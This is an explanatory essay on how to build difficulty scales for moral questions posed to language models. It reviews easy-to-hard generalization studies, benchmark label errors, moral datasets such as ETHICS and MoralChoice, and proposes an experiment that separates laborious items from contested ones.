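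An extreme example shows how much selection alone could raise agreement. Suppose that on each of 100 scenarios every model gives the same usual verdict with probability 0.95 and slips at random otherwise. About 23 scenarios will have at least one dissenter, with an average of 5.8 agreeing pairs. If the models answer those 23 again with the same probabilities, the average will rise to about 9. Real verdicts were steadier than this. In each mode, a model's three answers differed on at most 7 scenarios, so selection probably explains only part of the rise. A cleaner design would choose the disputed scenarios from one set of answers and measure agreement without reasoning on a second set. The 79 unanimous scenarios had the opposite problem, because agreement on them could only fall, and with reasoning four of them gained a dissenter.

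In most of the disputed scenarios, only one model also disagreed with the rest. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs implies that 15 of the 21 scenarios split four to one. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, Gemini approved of the push and the other four models refused. In the answers that Madur prints, Gemini rated its confidence at 5 out of 5 and the others rated theirs at 4. To the extent that these ratings mean anything, this looks more like disagreement between confident models than uncertainty within each one. On the trolley with a switch, where all the models approved, Claude rated its confidence at only 3. Claude's ratings therefore rank the switch as harder than the footbridge, while disagreement between the models ranks the footbridge as harder.

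### Agreement on contested questions

Mistaking hard scenarios for easy ones is a bigger danger for a difficulty scale. Ten of Madur's scenarios concern contemporary dilemmas, including editing the genes of embryos, autonomous weapons and predictive policing. His discussion describes these three as disputed, but his list of the 21 disputed scenarios includes only one of the ten, about whether to put AI safety ahead of a race for capability. The five models gave the same majority verdict on the other nine, so a scale based on agreement between models would classify all nine as easy. People disagree a good deal about these subjects, though the wording of a particular scenario may make it easier than its subject suggests, and Madur collected no human judgments to check.

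Agreement between people is informative mainly when they judge independently. The Reddit voters, for example, might have copied earlier comments. Language models from different companies are far from independent. They learn from much of the same public text, and developers then train them further to give answers that human raters prefer or that follow written guidelines, which may well be similar on sensitive subjects. Madur points out that all five models were almost certainly trained on discussions of the standard trolley problems, so they may agree because they learned the usual answer.

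He thinks this is less of a worry for contested questions, where philosophers have no consensus to memorise. Yet models can also converge on a contested question if each tends to produce the most common view. Suppose 60% of the relevant text opposes gene editing and 40% supports it. Five people drawn at random from a population with that split would all agree only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Five models that each give the majority view will agree every time, so the question will have a controversy score of zero among models, compared with 0.40 among people. Adding more models of the same sort won't change this.

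For questions with known answers, researchers can avoid some of these problems by computing difficulty from the right and wrong answers of thousands of models. Moral questions mostly lack the answer key this method requires.

Using a model's own behaviour to choose test cases creates a further problem for experiments that train on easy cases and test on hard ones. If the hard cases are those on which the model's verdict keeps changing, the model will score badly on them almost by definition, whatever label a researcher assigns. Using a different model to choose the cases reduces this effect but may not remove it, because models with similar training are likely to be unstable on some of the same cases.

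## Easy-to-hard experiments on questions with known answers

Science and mathematics questions usually have known answers, so a researcher can train a model on easy ones and count how many hard ones it then gets right. Several teams have done this and reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they measured difficulty in different ways. Their disagreement helps show what a difficulty scale has to do, for questions about ethics as well as physics.

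### Training on easy questions alone

Hase and colleagues reported an early and optimistic result in 2024, using the models of that time. They tested models on hard questions in three conditions: after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, and with no training at all. They then calculated the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR),

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised),

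where each term is a score on the hard test questions. If a model scores 50 with no training, 68 after easy training and 70 after hard training, the SGR is 18/20, or 0.9. Easy training has then given the model 90% of the benefit of hard training.

Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty, though no dataset had all of them. Six were school grade, experts' ratings, the number of reasoning steps, the type of cognitive skill required, and the lengths of the question and the answer. For the seventh, they counted a question as hard if smaller language models gave the correct answer a low probability.

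In most tests, the training consisted of only eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leave the model unchanged. Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which adjusts a model through further training, and fitting a simple classifier to the model's internal activations, using 160 examples for each method. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the examples in the prompt.

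| Questions | Easy | Hard | SGR, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | grades 3 to 5 | grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| School science (ARC) | lowest expert rating | highest expert rating | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
| School science (ARC) | remembering, understanding | analysing, evaluating | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| Science, maths and computing (MMLU) | high school | college | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| Yes-or-no trivia (StrategyQA) | 1 or 2 steps | 4 or 5 steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
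| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8k) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

Training on easy questions recovered about 70% to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning gave similar results, except on the hard arithmetic problems, where training on easy questions helped less.

Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The interval for the trivia questions runs from −0.21 to 1.65, so easy training might have been useless or better than hard training. SGR is hard to estimate because it divides one difference by another, and the differences can be small. In the example above, a two-point error in the easy score changes the SGR by 0.1. If hard training had raised the score by only four points, the same error would change it by 0.5.

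Models did worse on harder questions by almost all of the seven measures, but the correlations between the measures were fairly low, so a question could be hard by one measure and easy by another. Hase and colleagues concluded that researchers should test easy-to-hard generalization with several measures.

Recovery may also fall as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grows. When Hase and colleagues tested Llama 2 on college questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap and examples from third-grade science recovered 57%.

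It is still surprising that third-grade questions helped so much, since ten of them could hardly teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. They couldn't check whether the model's original training data included the hard questions and their answers. If it did, some of that knowledge would be memorized answers.

### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

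Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less generalization. They measured difficulty with item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model, with language models as the test-takers. Here, unlike with the moral dilemmas, the score D measures difficulty, because the questions have correct answers.

Kordi and colleagues collected results from a public leaderboard for six datasets, covering between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each. The datasets included school science, competition mathematics and long stories such as murder mysteries. The researchers estimated the difficulty of every question, sorted each dataset from easiest to hardest, and cut it into ten equal bins. Then they fine-tuned a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared its scores with those from before fine-tuning.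 They repeated this for every bin, with seven models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Models usually improved most on difficulty bins close to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but much worse on those from about the middle of the scale upwards. When the training and test bins were far apart in difficulty, training sometimes left models worse than before. This problem occurred in both directions. In one collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered scores on the easiest ones.

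The new scale also had little to do with human measures of difficulty. For example, one third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It falls in the hardest bin, and three large models got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm that dams can do falls in the easiest. In the arithmetic problems, difficulty for models correlated at 0.49 with the number of reasoning steps, but in the competition problems the correlation was −0.08. (All the competition problems came from that dataset's top difficulty level, which left less variation for a human measure to pick up.)

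### Why the conclusions differ

Kordi and colleagues think that human scales make generalization look easier than it is. If third-grade and eighth-grade questions are about equally hard for a model, then generalizing from one to the other takes little, and an SGR near 1 is unsurprising. This is a good explanation of how the results could differ, but it doesn't show that the human scale was wrong. Researchers want to train on easy questions because people can't reliably label hard ones, so the scale should measure difficulty for people, though a scale based on models is better for predicting where a model will fail.

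Ten bins also allow much wider gaps between training and test questions than a division into easy, medium and hard, because the easiest and hardest tenths differ more in difficulty than the easiest and hardest thirds. The two studies are consistent on the effect of the gap, since Hase and colleagues also saw recovery decline as it widened.

The studies also measured success differently. Kordi and colleagues reported how many points a model gained, but didn't compare that with the gain from training on questions in the same bin. Suppose a model scores 20 on the hardest bin before training, 21 after easy training, and 21 after training on other questions from the hardest bin. Measured in points, easy training barely generalized, but the SGR is 1 because it helped as much as training on the hardest questions. A little training of any kind may not help with the hardest questions. That can't explain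 the cases where training on a distant bin made a model worse.

Kordi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily, adjusting all of a model's parameters and going through the examples five times. This could overwrite useful behavior that a few examples in a prompt would leave unchanged. They saw a similar effect with the competition problems, where fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions made every model considerably worse. They replaced those solutions with correct ones that models had written. A drop in scores after training can therefore reflect the style of the solutions rather than the difficulty of the problems.

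*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the training method can affect results. The models had to work out the shortest time needed to finish a task, such as making a salad, when some steps can happen at once. A small model trained only on questions and final answers got about 24% of new problems right. The same model got about 70% right when trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers, although this took far more computation.

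### Later results with reinforcement learning

Experiments with reinforcement learning have not settled the disagreement. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training on easy tasks raised a model's score on hard tasks by 60.1 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The paper suggests that the model adapted to the environment, which the easy and hard tasks share.

*POPE* (2026) reports no meaningful transfer from easy to hard reasoning problems. Adding easy problems to a training set of hard ones sped up progress at first, but the model eventually solved fewer hard problems than one trained only on hard problems. Transfer may depend on the kind of task, since knowing how to use a shop's website may help with any purchase, while a hard proof may need an idea that never comes up in easy ones.

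Results can even vary between tasks in one study. *Learning from Less* (2026) found that models trained on easy counting questions did well on other easy ones but failed on harder ones, while models trained on a mixture of difficulty levels did about equally well at every level. On spatial questions, both kinds of training generalized to a similar extent.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model trains on its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning produced quick gains and then stalled. Reinforcement learning was slower but kept improving, and its advantage was greatest on the hardest problems.

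Training on a range of difficulties is probably safer than training at either extreme. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) finds that models trained only on very easy or very hard mathematics generally did worse than models trained on a varied collection. But the easy, hard and varied problems came from three different datasets, so topic or style may explain some of the difference.

### What a difficulty scale needs

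A difficulty scale should put questions in much the same order whichever raters or models supply the data. Otherwise, which questions count as "hard" depends on which raters or models were sampled. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated the difficulty of 14,042 questions from the answers of 1,000 models. Estimates from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.992, but estimates from older and more recent models correlated at only 0.832. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, about 60% of the hardest tenth of questions for older models would also be in the hardest tenth for recent ones, compared with about 90% for the random halves.

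The order of difficulty also varied between families of models. Between 30% and 45% of questions were noticeably easier or harder for one of three other families than for Llama models of similar overall ability. A scale can therefore give a very precise average that doesn't describe any particular model well.

Difficulty must also be measured independently of the test score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions by tossing a coin, and a researcher labels the 50 it gets wrong as hard. If the model answers those 50 again, it will get about 25 right, so its score on hard questions will rise from 0% to about 50% with no training. Basing the labels on repeated attempts reduces this problem, as does measuring the untrained model's score again after choosing the hard questions. The WebShop study based difficulty on eight attempts by a single model, while *POPE* used 128.

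Using thousands of models reduces the influence of any one of them, but many leaderboard models are closely related. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of family and size. Reassuringly, Kordi and colleagues found that newer models not used in the estimates also scored lower on the harder bins.

Easy and hard questions shouldn't differ systematically in other ways, such as topic or length. If most easy questions are about biology and most hard ones are about physics, a model may fail on the hard ones simply because it hasn't learned physics. In Paquin and Jain's data, a question's subject alone explained about 14% of the variation in difficulty, roughly as much as a language model's representation of the whole question did. Format can matter too. When Lin and colleagues trained models on the planning problems written as computer code or as graphs,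 the models often failed to solve the same problems in ordinary English. If the easy questions had been in one format and the hard ones in another, this failure would have looked like a failure of easy-to-hard generalization.

Researchers can control for these differences by comparing easy and hard questions on the same topic, in the same format and of about the same length. They can't match questions on length when length is the measure of difficulty, as in some of Hase and colleagues' tests.

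Bad question writing is harder to control for. *BenchMarker* (2026) finds that multiple-choice questions with several writing flaws are often harder for models. The answer options alone can make a question hard. One of Kordi and colleagues' examples asks how many people a polling company needs to survey for a given margin of error. The usual formula gives 1,536.64. The options include both 1,536 and the correct answer, 1,537, so someone who knows the method can still get the question wrong by rounding down.

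Finally, the hard questions need trustworthy labels. A wrong answer key makes a question look hard, because the best models answer correctly and are marked wrong. Reviewers of MMLU had found errors in about 6% of the questions they checked, and Paquin and Jain estimated the average difficulty of the flawed questions at 1.86, against −0.10 for the rest. If difficulty varies as much within each group as it does across the whole dataset, roughly a fifth of the questions in the hardest tenth would contain errors.

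The choice of statistical model affects whether researchers notice this. A more flexible version of item response theory adds three parameters to the Rasch formula:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(A − D))).

Here c is the chance that a very weak model is marked correct, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and d is the chance that an extremely strong model is marked correct. If a question has a wrong answer key, d should be low. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used this idea to search seven benchmarks for errors. Leaving aside subjective questions, another language model classified about 95% of the 200 most suspicious ones as mislabelled. The method also picked out questions with no single defensible answer.

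Kordi and colleagues tried the flexible version and rejected it because it gave middling difficulty scores to questions that no model could answer. The Rasch model rates those questions hardest, which makes sense if they are truly hard but not if the answer key is wrong. A researcher could use the flexible version to remove suspicious questions and the Rasch model to rank the rest.

The effect of label errors depends on where they occur. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong at random and models never match the wrong ones, scores of 50, 68 and 70 become 40, 54.4 and 56, and the SGR is still 0.9. Errors in the hard *training* labels can make easy training look better than it is, because they lower the hard-training score it is compared with. Hase and colleagues found that with 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels wrong, easy training gave better results than hard training on hard MMLU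 questions.

Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. If people tend to make the same mistake on hard questions, a model trained on their hard labels can learn the mistake and score well on a test whose labels contain it. A model trained on easy questions may be marked wrong for correct answers, which lowers its SGR.

Hase and colleagues avoided most of this by using only questions that people had already labelled reliably. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that are almost impossible to label accurately, however much effort people put in, such as unsolved scientific problems. Many hard moral questions may also be of this kind.

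## Moral datasets tried as difficulty scales

Repeating the easy-to-hard experiments with moral questions requires a large set of items already sorted by difficulty. Three existing datasets separate easy items from hard ones, but by different criteria: whether a model gets the item wrong, whether the designers wrote a conflict into it, or how evenly people divide over it.

### ETHICS: hard for a small model

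*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. The researchers wanted clear cases rather than dilemmas, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. Paid workers wrote most of the examples. For justice, duty and commonsense morality, five other workers relabelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. They also took longer stories from r/AmItheAsshole, but only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

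ETHICS nevertheless has a Hard Test. To choose its items, the researchers trained two small language models on four fifths of the examples and measured their errors on the remaining fifth. They did this five times, dividing the examples differently each time, and put the examples with the largest errors in the Hard Test. This method, known as adversarial filtering, is meant to remove examples that a model can get right from superficial cues, such as a word that appears mostly in descriptions of bad behaviour.

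*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses 1,008 Hard Test items about what people are entitled to. In its example, a woman says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. The claim counts as reasonable if her reason is that it is their anniversary, and unreasonable if her reason is that she cheated on him. Hardly anyone would struggle with this, but a model that relies on typical words might, because the two versions are worded almost identically.

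The commonsense part has 3,885 items in the normal Test and 3,964 in the Hard Test. Guessing would score 50% on either.

| Model | Normal Test | Hard Test |
|---|---|---|
| Word averaging (ignores word order) | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 73.3% | 66.0% |

BERT-base, a close relative of one of the two models used to select the items, scored 38 points lower on the Hard Test than on the normal items, while GPT-3 scored only 7 points lower. GPT-3 did worse than BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on the normal items but better than both on the hard ones. Unlike them, it had not been trained on thousands of ETHICS examples, so it had less opportunity to learn the superficial cues that the filter removes. The Hard Test is therefore hardest for models like those used to select it. Its items were not selected for being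 dilemmas, although *Ethic-BERT* (Mahadi, Safwan and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as isolating "complex ethical dilemmas".

Some of the items may also be hard because their labels are doubtful. If 60% of people favour one answer to an item, at least four out of five workers will agree on an answer 42% of the time, and in a fifth of those cases they will agree on the minority's answer. There may be few such items, because the workers tried to write clear examples, but adversarial filtering would concentrate them in the Hard Test. Suppose that 2% of the candidates have a mistaken label and that the models get all of these "wrong". If the Hard Test takes the worst fifth of the candidates, 10% of its labels will be mistaken. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an extra round of agreement checks for the normal Test, but not for the Hard Test.

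Later scores are hard to compare with these. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, found that GPT-4 did much better than earlier models. Yet *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 67% to 84% on 100 commonsense items, below what RoBERTa-large achieved in 2020. RoBERTa-large may have benefited from learning from the training examples how the ETHICS workers use the word "wrong". Researchers still use the Hard Test, for example in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which tests models that score a chatbot's answers. But nobody seems to have published a Hard Test score for a leading model of 2026, so it isn't clear whether these items are still hard for the best systems.

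Parts of ETHICS are only loosely about morality. The task in the well-being items is to pick the more pleasant of two events, such as eating a sour apple and eating a laundry pod. Hancox-Li (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, also questions building the test around moral theories, because philosophers designed these theories to systematise moral considerations, not to measure how anyone reasons.

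### MoralChoice: hard by design

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) designed moral scenarios at two levels of difficulty. Their MoralChoice survey has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one of two actions is clearly preferable, and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, in which neither clearly is. In one low-ambiguity scenario, you are driving towards a pedestrian crossing the street, and you can slow down or accelerate and hit them. In one high-ambiguity scenario, your terminally ill mother is in constant pain and asks you to help her die.

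Scherrer and colleagues gave the survey to 28 models, asking each question in six forms to reduce the effect of wording. Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some had firm preferences even there, and those of GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 largely agreed. Their agreement doesn't show that assisted suicide is an easy question, since these models may have had similar training.

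In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short, irrelevant story, such as one about a foul smell, before each scenario. Unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, over 30% less likely on average to follow the moral rule at stake in low-ambiguity scenarios. Neutral and pleasant stories also made it less likely to follow the rule, so much of the effect came from adding any text at all. The other models, which included GPT-4.1, changed less. These results suggest that an item designed to be easy can be hard for a particular model.

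The high-ambiguity scenarios may also be hard for more than one reason. Shaw and colleagues describe them as dilemmas in which both actions break a moral rule. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes them as cases whose moral status depends on context, and uses scenarios in which only one rule is at stake. For example, whether you should tell a white lie may depend on facts that a one-sentence scenario leaves out. A reader might then hesitate because information is missing rather than because two duties conflict.

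### The Moral Dilemma Dataset: hard for a community

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how far people agree. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 disputes from r/AmItheAsshole and 51,776 verdicts from commenters, an average of 32 per dispute. Each dispute's consensus level is the share of commenters who gave the more common verdict. It ranges from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (everyone agrees) and equals 1 minus the controversy score.

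In one dispute, a 16-year-old cashier doesn't know she has to keep the receipts for discounted drinks. Her supervisor, her 20-year-old sister, files a disciplinary report, although the rules call for a verbal warning first. Their parents think this is too harsh. Russo and colleagues print the story without its consensus level.

The dataset divides the disputes into five bands by consensus level, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0. Each band holds 323 or 324 disputes. A random sample would be unlikely to be this even, so the dataset doesn't show how common divided disputes are on the forum. The bands are also imprecise. If a community is evenly divided, 32 voters from it will produce a consensus level of 0.6 or more about 22% of the time.

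Russo and colleagues tested how closely models match people by asking each model about a dispute as many times as there were human verdicts, then comparing the two shares of "acceptable" answers. The shares differed by an average of about 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 22 for a panel of all ten models. The match was close when nearly all the commenters agreed. On the most divided disputes, the gap rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 31 for the panel. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

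We should expect a model that keeps giving the same answer to show a wider gap on divided disputes. The table shows the gap for two imaginary respondents, using the midpoint of each band and ignoring sampling error.

| Consensus level | Always gives the majority verdict | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 45 points | 5 points |
| 0.6–0.7 | 35 points | 15 points |
| 0.7–0.8 | 25 points | 25 points |
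| 0.8–0.9 | 15 points | 35 points |
| 0.9–1.0 | 5 points | 45 points |

Both respondents have an average gap of 25 points, the same as the GPT models. The model that always sides with the majority looks worst on the divided disputes, although it always identifies the majority's view correctly. The real models' gap on the most divided disputes was below 45 points, so they varied their answers somewhat, but Russo and colleagues found that even the best ones often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

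Some of the gap may also come from how the researchers prepared the stories. They had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in the third person so that models wouldn't recognise posts they had seen in training. The commenters judged the person who wrote the original post, but the retelling of the cashier's story doesn't show which sister that was. A model asked whether "the main actor" behaved acceptably could judge both sisters as the commenters did and still give the opposite verdict, because it took the other sister to be the main actor.

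### One item, three ranks

The three scales would often rank the same item differently. ETHICS and the Moral Dilemma Dataset even share a source, r/AmItheAsshole. A forum story needs at least 95% agreement to enter ETHICS, so every forum story in the Hard Test would probably be in the easiest band of the Moral Dilemma Dataset. (The match is inexact because ETHICS counts upvotes and the newer dataset counts comments.)

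Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 contentious forum stories, on which voters split between 40–60 and 60–40. They left these unlabeled and used them to test whether a model is less certain about stories that divide people. Given one contentious story and one clear one, RoBERTa-large was less certain about the contentious one 69% of the time, compared with 58% for BERT-large and 56% for ALBERT-xxlarge. Guessing would give 50%. At least in these older models, uncertainty was a poor guide to human disagreement.

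A dilemma designed to pose a moral conflict can still produce broad agreement. The footbridge dilemma would qualify as high-ambiguity, but 85% of the students in Cummins and Cummins's untimed group refused to push, which would put it in the second-easiest band for consensus.

A model trained on clear items could therefore pass one of these tests and fail another. Success on the Hard Test would show that the model no longer depends on certain superficial cues. High-ambiguity scenarios have no correct answer to score against, while divided disputes have a majority verdict that a researcher must first determine.

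### When the label is a vote

Researchers often label an item by asking a few people and taking the majority verdict. If a share p of the population favours a verdict, the chance that at least three raters out of five choose it is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

When 95% of people favour a verdict, the raters' majority picks it 99.9% of the time. At 80% the figure is 94%, and at 60% it is 68%. A model that knew the population perfectly and always gave its majority verdict would therefore score 99.9% on items with 95% agreement and 68% on items with 60%. All of that drop would come from the labels, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model's moral judgment is worse on hard questions.

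Using more raters makes the majority label a more reliable record of what most people think, although the minority may still be right. With 101 raters, the majority verdict on an item that divides the population 60–40 matches the population's majority verdict about 98% of the time.

Noisy labels also hide differences between models. Suppose one model gives the population's verdict on 90% of the 60–40 items and another on 80%. With labels from five raters, their expected scores are 64.6% and 61.0%, so a 10-point difference shrinks to less than 4. The Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) is a ratio of such differences, so estimating it would take many more items.

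For some purposes, researchers can accept the labels as a convention. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses ETHICS to study whether social pressure moves a model towards or away from the labelled answer, and explicitly does not treat the labels as moral truth. That movement can be measured even if some labels are wrong, but an easy-to-hard experiment needs correct labels because it tests whether the model gets the hard items right.

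### Predicting the split

A researcher can avoid choosing one label by asking the model to predict the distribution of verdicts. If 60% of people blame the author in a dispute, the best prediction is 60%, and a model that predicts this is not penalized for the disagreement among people.

Russo and colleagues tried to bring models closer to the human distribution. They sorted the reasons in the commenters' replies into 60 values, such as autonomy, honesty and care. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values in their reasons, while the commenters' ten most common made up 35.2%. They then gave a model a different set of values for each answer, drawn at random according to how often commenters mentioned them on that topic. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and the gap on the most divided disputes from 31 to 5.

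The improvement on the divided disputes is less impressive than it looks. Random values make a model's answers vary, and varied answers are nearly enough to match people who are split almost evenly. A coin tossed 32 times per dispute would miss by only about 8 points on average. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss by about 7 points over 32 answers, so a gap of five points is smaller than expected. Perhaps errors in opposite directions cancelled out somewhere in the calculation. The smaller average gap over all the disputes is better evidence, because coin tosses would be far off on disputes where people agree.

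Even perfect predictions would show only that a model can tell what people think, not that it judges well. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a perfect forecaster would have predicted majority support for it. A pollster can predict how voters will divide over the death penalty without having considered whether it is right. If a model improves at this task after training on clear cases, that shows only that it has become better at predicting opinion.

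This would still be useful, since a chatbot could then tell users when a question is contested. If what is right depends on what people would accept after reflection, their present opinions are also some evidence of what is right. But the forum's verdicts are quick reactions to a stranger's post, and a model could predict them perfectly without being able to predict how they would change if people thought longer.

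### Training on clear cases

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on clear moral cases and tests it on contested ones. The closest work uses weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's answers. The weaker model stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are.

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, tried this on the commonsense part of ETHICS. They trained a weak model on 6,955 examples with the correct labels, had it label another 6,955, and trained a strong model on those labels. To try to select the better labels, they also asked the weak model each question several times with the answer options in different orders, and kept the half of the questions it answered most consistently. The table shows scores on the normal Test, with the same number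 of training examples for the plain and filtered versions.

| Weak model, strong model | Weak model alone | Strong model, all weak labels | Strong model, filtered weak labels | Strong model, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B | 79.0% | 67.2% | 81.3% | 84.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | 79.0% | 73.4% | 81.6% | 89.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | 79.0% | 60.5% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
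| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 82.9% | 86.5% |

The strong model did worse than its teacher in every pairing when trained on all the weak labels. It did much better when trained on the filtered labels, beating its teacher in three of the four pairings. Guo and Yang also kept all the questions but gave more weight to the more consistent answers, which beat plain training in every pairing too.

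Consistency is a marker of difficulty, so training on the filtered data amounts to training on the items that the weak model found easy. The test items were ordinary ETHICS cases on which people agree, so the result doesn't show that training on easy items generalizes to hard ones. The filtered data also included the same questions with their options reordered, which keeps a strong model from learning to favour whichever option comes first. Guo and Yang didn't test reordering without selection or weighting, so some of the gain may come from the reordering rather than from training on easy items.

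An earlier study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), found less benefit from selecting labels. It tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, four of them parts of ETHICS. Training only on the labels that the weak model was most confident about helped when around 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Selection still helped in Guo and Yang's study, although their weak models were about that accurate or better. The two studies selected labels differently, and the earlier one kept only the most confident 5% to 20%. Its charts omit the names of the datasets, so nobody outside the project can tell what the results were on the moral ones.

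Other work bears on whether clear moral cases could teach a model anything about contested ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that a model trained on moral situations does well on a new one mainly if it resembles something in the training data. In one test, BERT had to name the moral value at stake. Throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from your mother both come under respect for authority, although their descriptions have almost nothing in common. On one dataset, adding training examples, up to about 210,000, did not improve performance on new situations. On a comparable test of whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, accuracy kept rising towards 100% as examples were added.

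If Liu and colleagues are right, a model trained on clear cases about dinners and dog-walking might fail on assisted suicide just because the subject is new. However, BERT is a small, old model, and people may disagree about which value a situation involves. Disagreement in the labels would then make scores level off, as it does for a model that always gives the majority verdict.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may need little teaching on clear cases. A method that uses no human labels raised commonsense scores on ETHICS from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for a Mistral model, apparently because the models had already learned most of these judgments from ordinary text. This fits Hase and colleagues' idea that easy examples bring out knowledge a model already has. But ordinary text contains both answers to a question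 that divides people, and it's unclear which one training on easy cases would bring out.

### A proposed experiment

A better experiment would separate moral items that take effort to judge but end in agreement from items that stay contested. Nobody seems to have run the experiment proposed below.

The researcher would write items in families that share a topic, length and format. One family could be about a clinic that is short of a drug. In the easy version, every patient needs one dose and has the same chance of survival, and the question is whether to leave doses unused. The laborious version is the problem with twelve doses and two strains of a disease. In the contested version, the clinic can save either three children or four people in their seventies.

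About 100 people would first answer each item quickly and rate their confidence, while the researcher recorded their response times. Later they would see any facts that people had found unclear, along with the best arguments for each answer, and answer again without a time limit. They would not see each other's verdicts, because people might agree just to avoid standing alone. They would also rate the strength of the case on each side, and some would take the small-improvement test. A few weeks later they would answer once more.

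| Type of item | Quick answers | After reflection | A few weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | fast, nearly unanimous | nearly unanimous | same answer |
| Laborious | slow or split | nearly unanimous | same answer |
| Contested, with firm views | split, often confident | split | same answer |
| Contested, with wavering views | split, unsure | split | often a different answer |

An item could count as agreed if at least 90 of the 100 people gave the same answer after reflection. A question that divides the population 80 to 20 would pass this test less than 1% of the time, whereas in a sample of five people, at least four would agree on it 74% of the time. An item could count as contested if fewer than 70 people gave the more common answer, and the researcher would leave out the items in between. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so the researcher should also report results for other cut-offs.

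The researcher would then train one copy of a model on easy items and another on laborious ones, and compare both with an untrained copy on new laborious items. People agree on the labels for laborious items, so the SGR would mean much the same as it does in physics. Contested items would have no correct label, so for those the researcher would report how well each copy predicts the split in people's answers and how often it changes its verdict when asked again. The researcher would also compare the reasons given, because two respondents can reach the same verdict on different grounds. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) makes this comparison between people and models on items adapted from ETHICS.

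A single score for "hard" items would hide most of this. Suppose half the hard items are laborious and half are contested, with the contested items labeled by a vote among a few annotators. One model scores 95% on the laborious items and 55% on the contested ones, while another scores 82% and 68%. Both average 75%, although the first is better at working out answers and the second is better at guessing what most people think.

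### What if people never agree?

Reflection may not produce agreement on moral questions. Extra time barely changes people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas, and the teenagers who spent a weekend on the ethics of genetic technology became more confident but still disagreed. If so, the laborious category might contain only problems like the clinic's, where everyone accepts the moral premise and the work is arithmetic. An experiment on those items would measure a model's arithmetic rather than its moral judgment.

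The best reply is that the experiment tests for agreement rather than assuming it. If hardly any items moved from a split to near-unanimity, that would be evidence that moral questions can't support the kind of easy-to-hard experiment used in physics, and it would be better to learn this before training any models.

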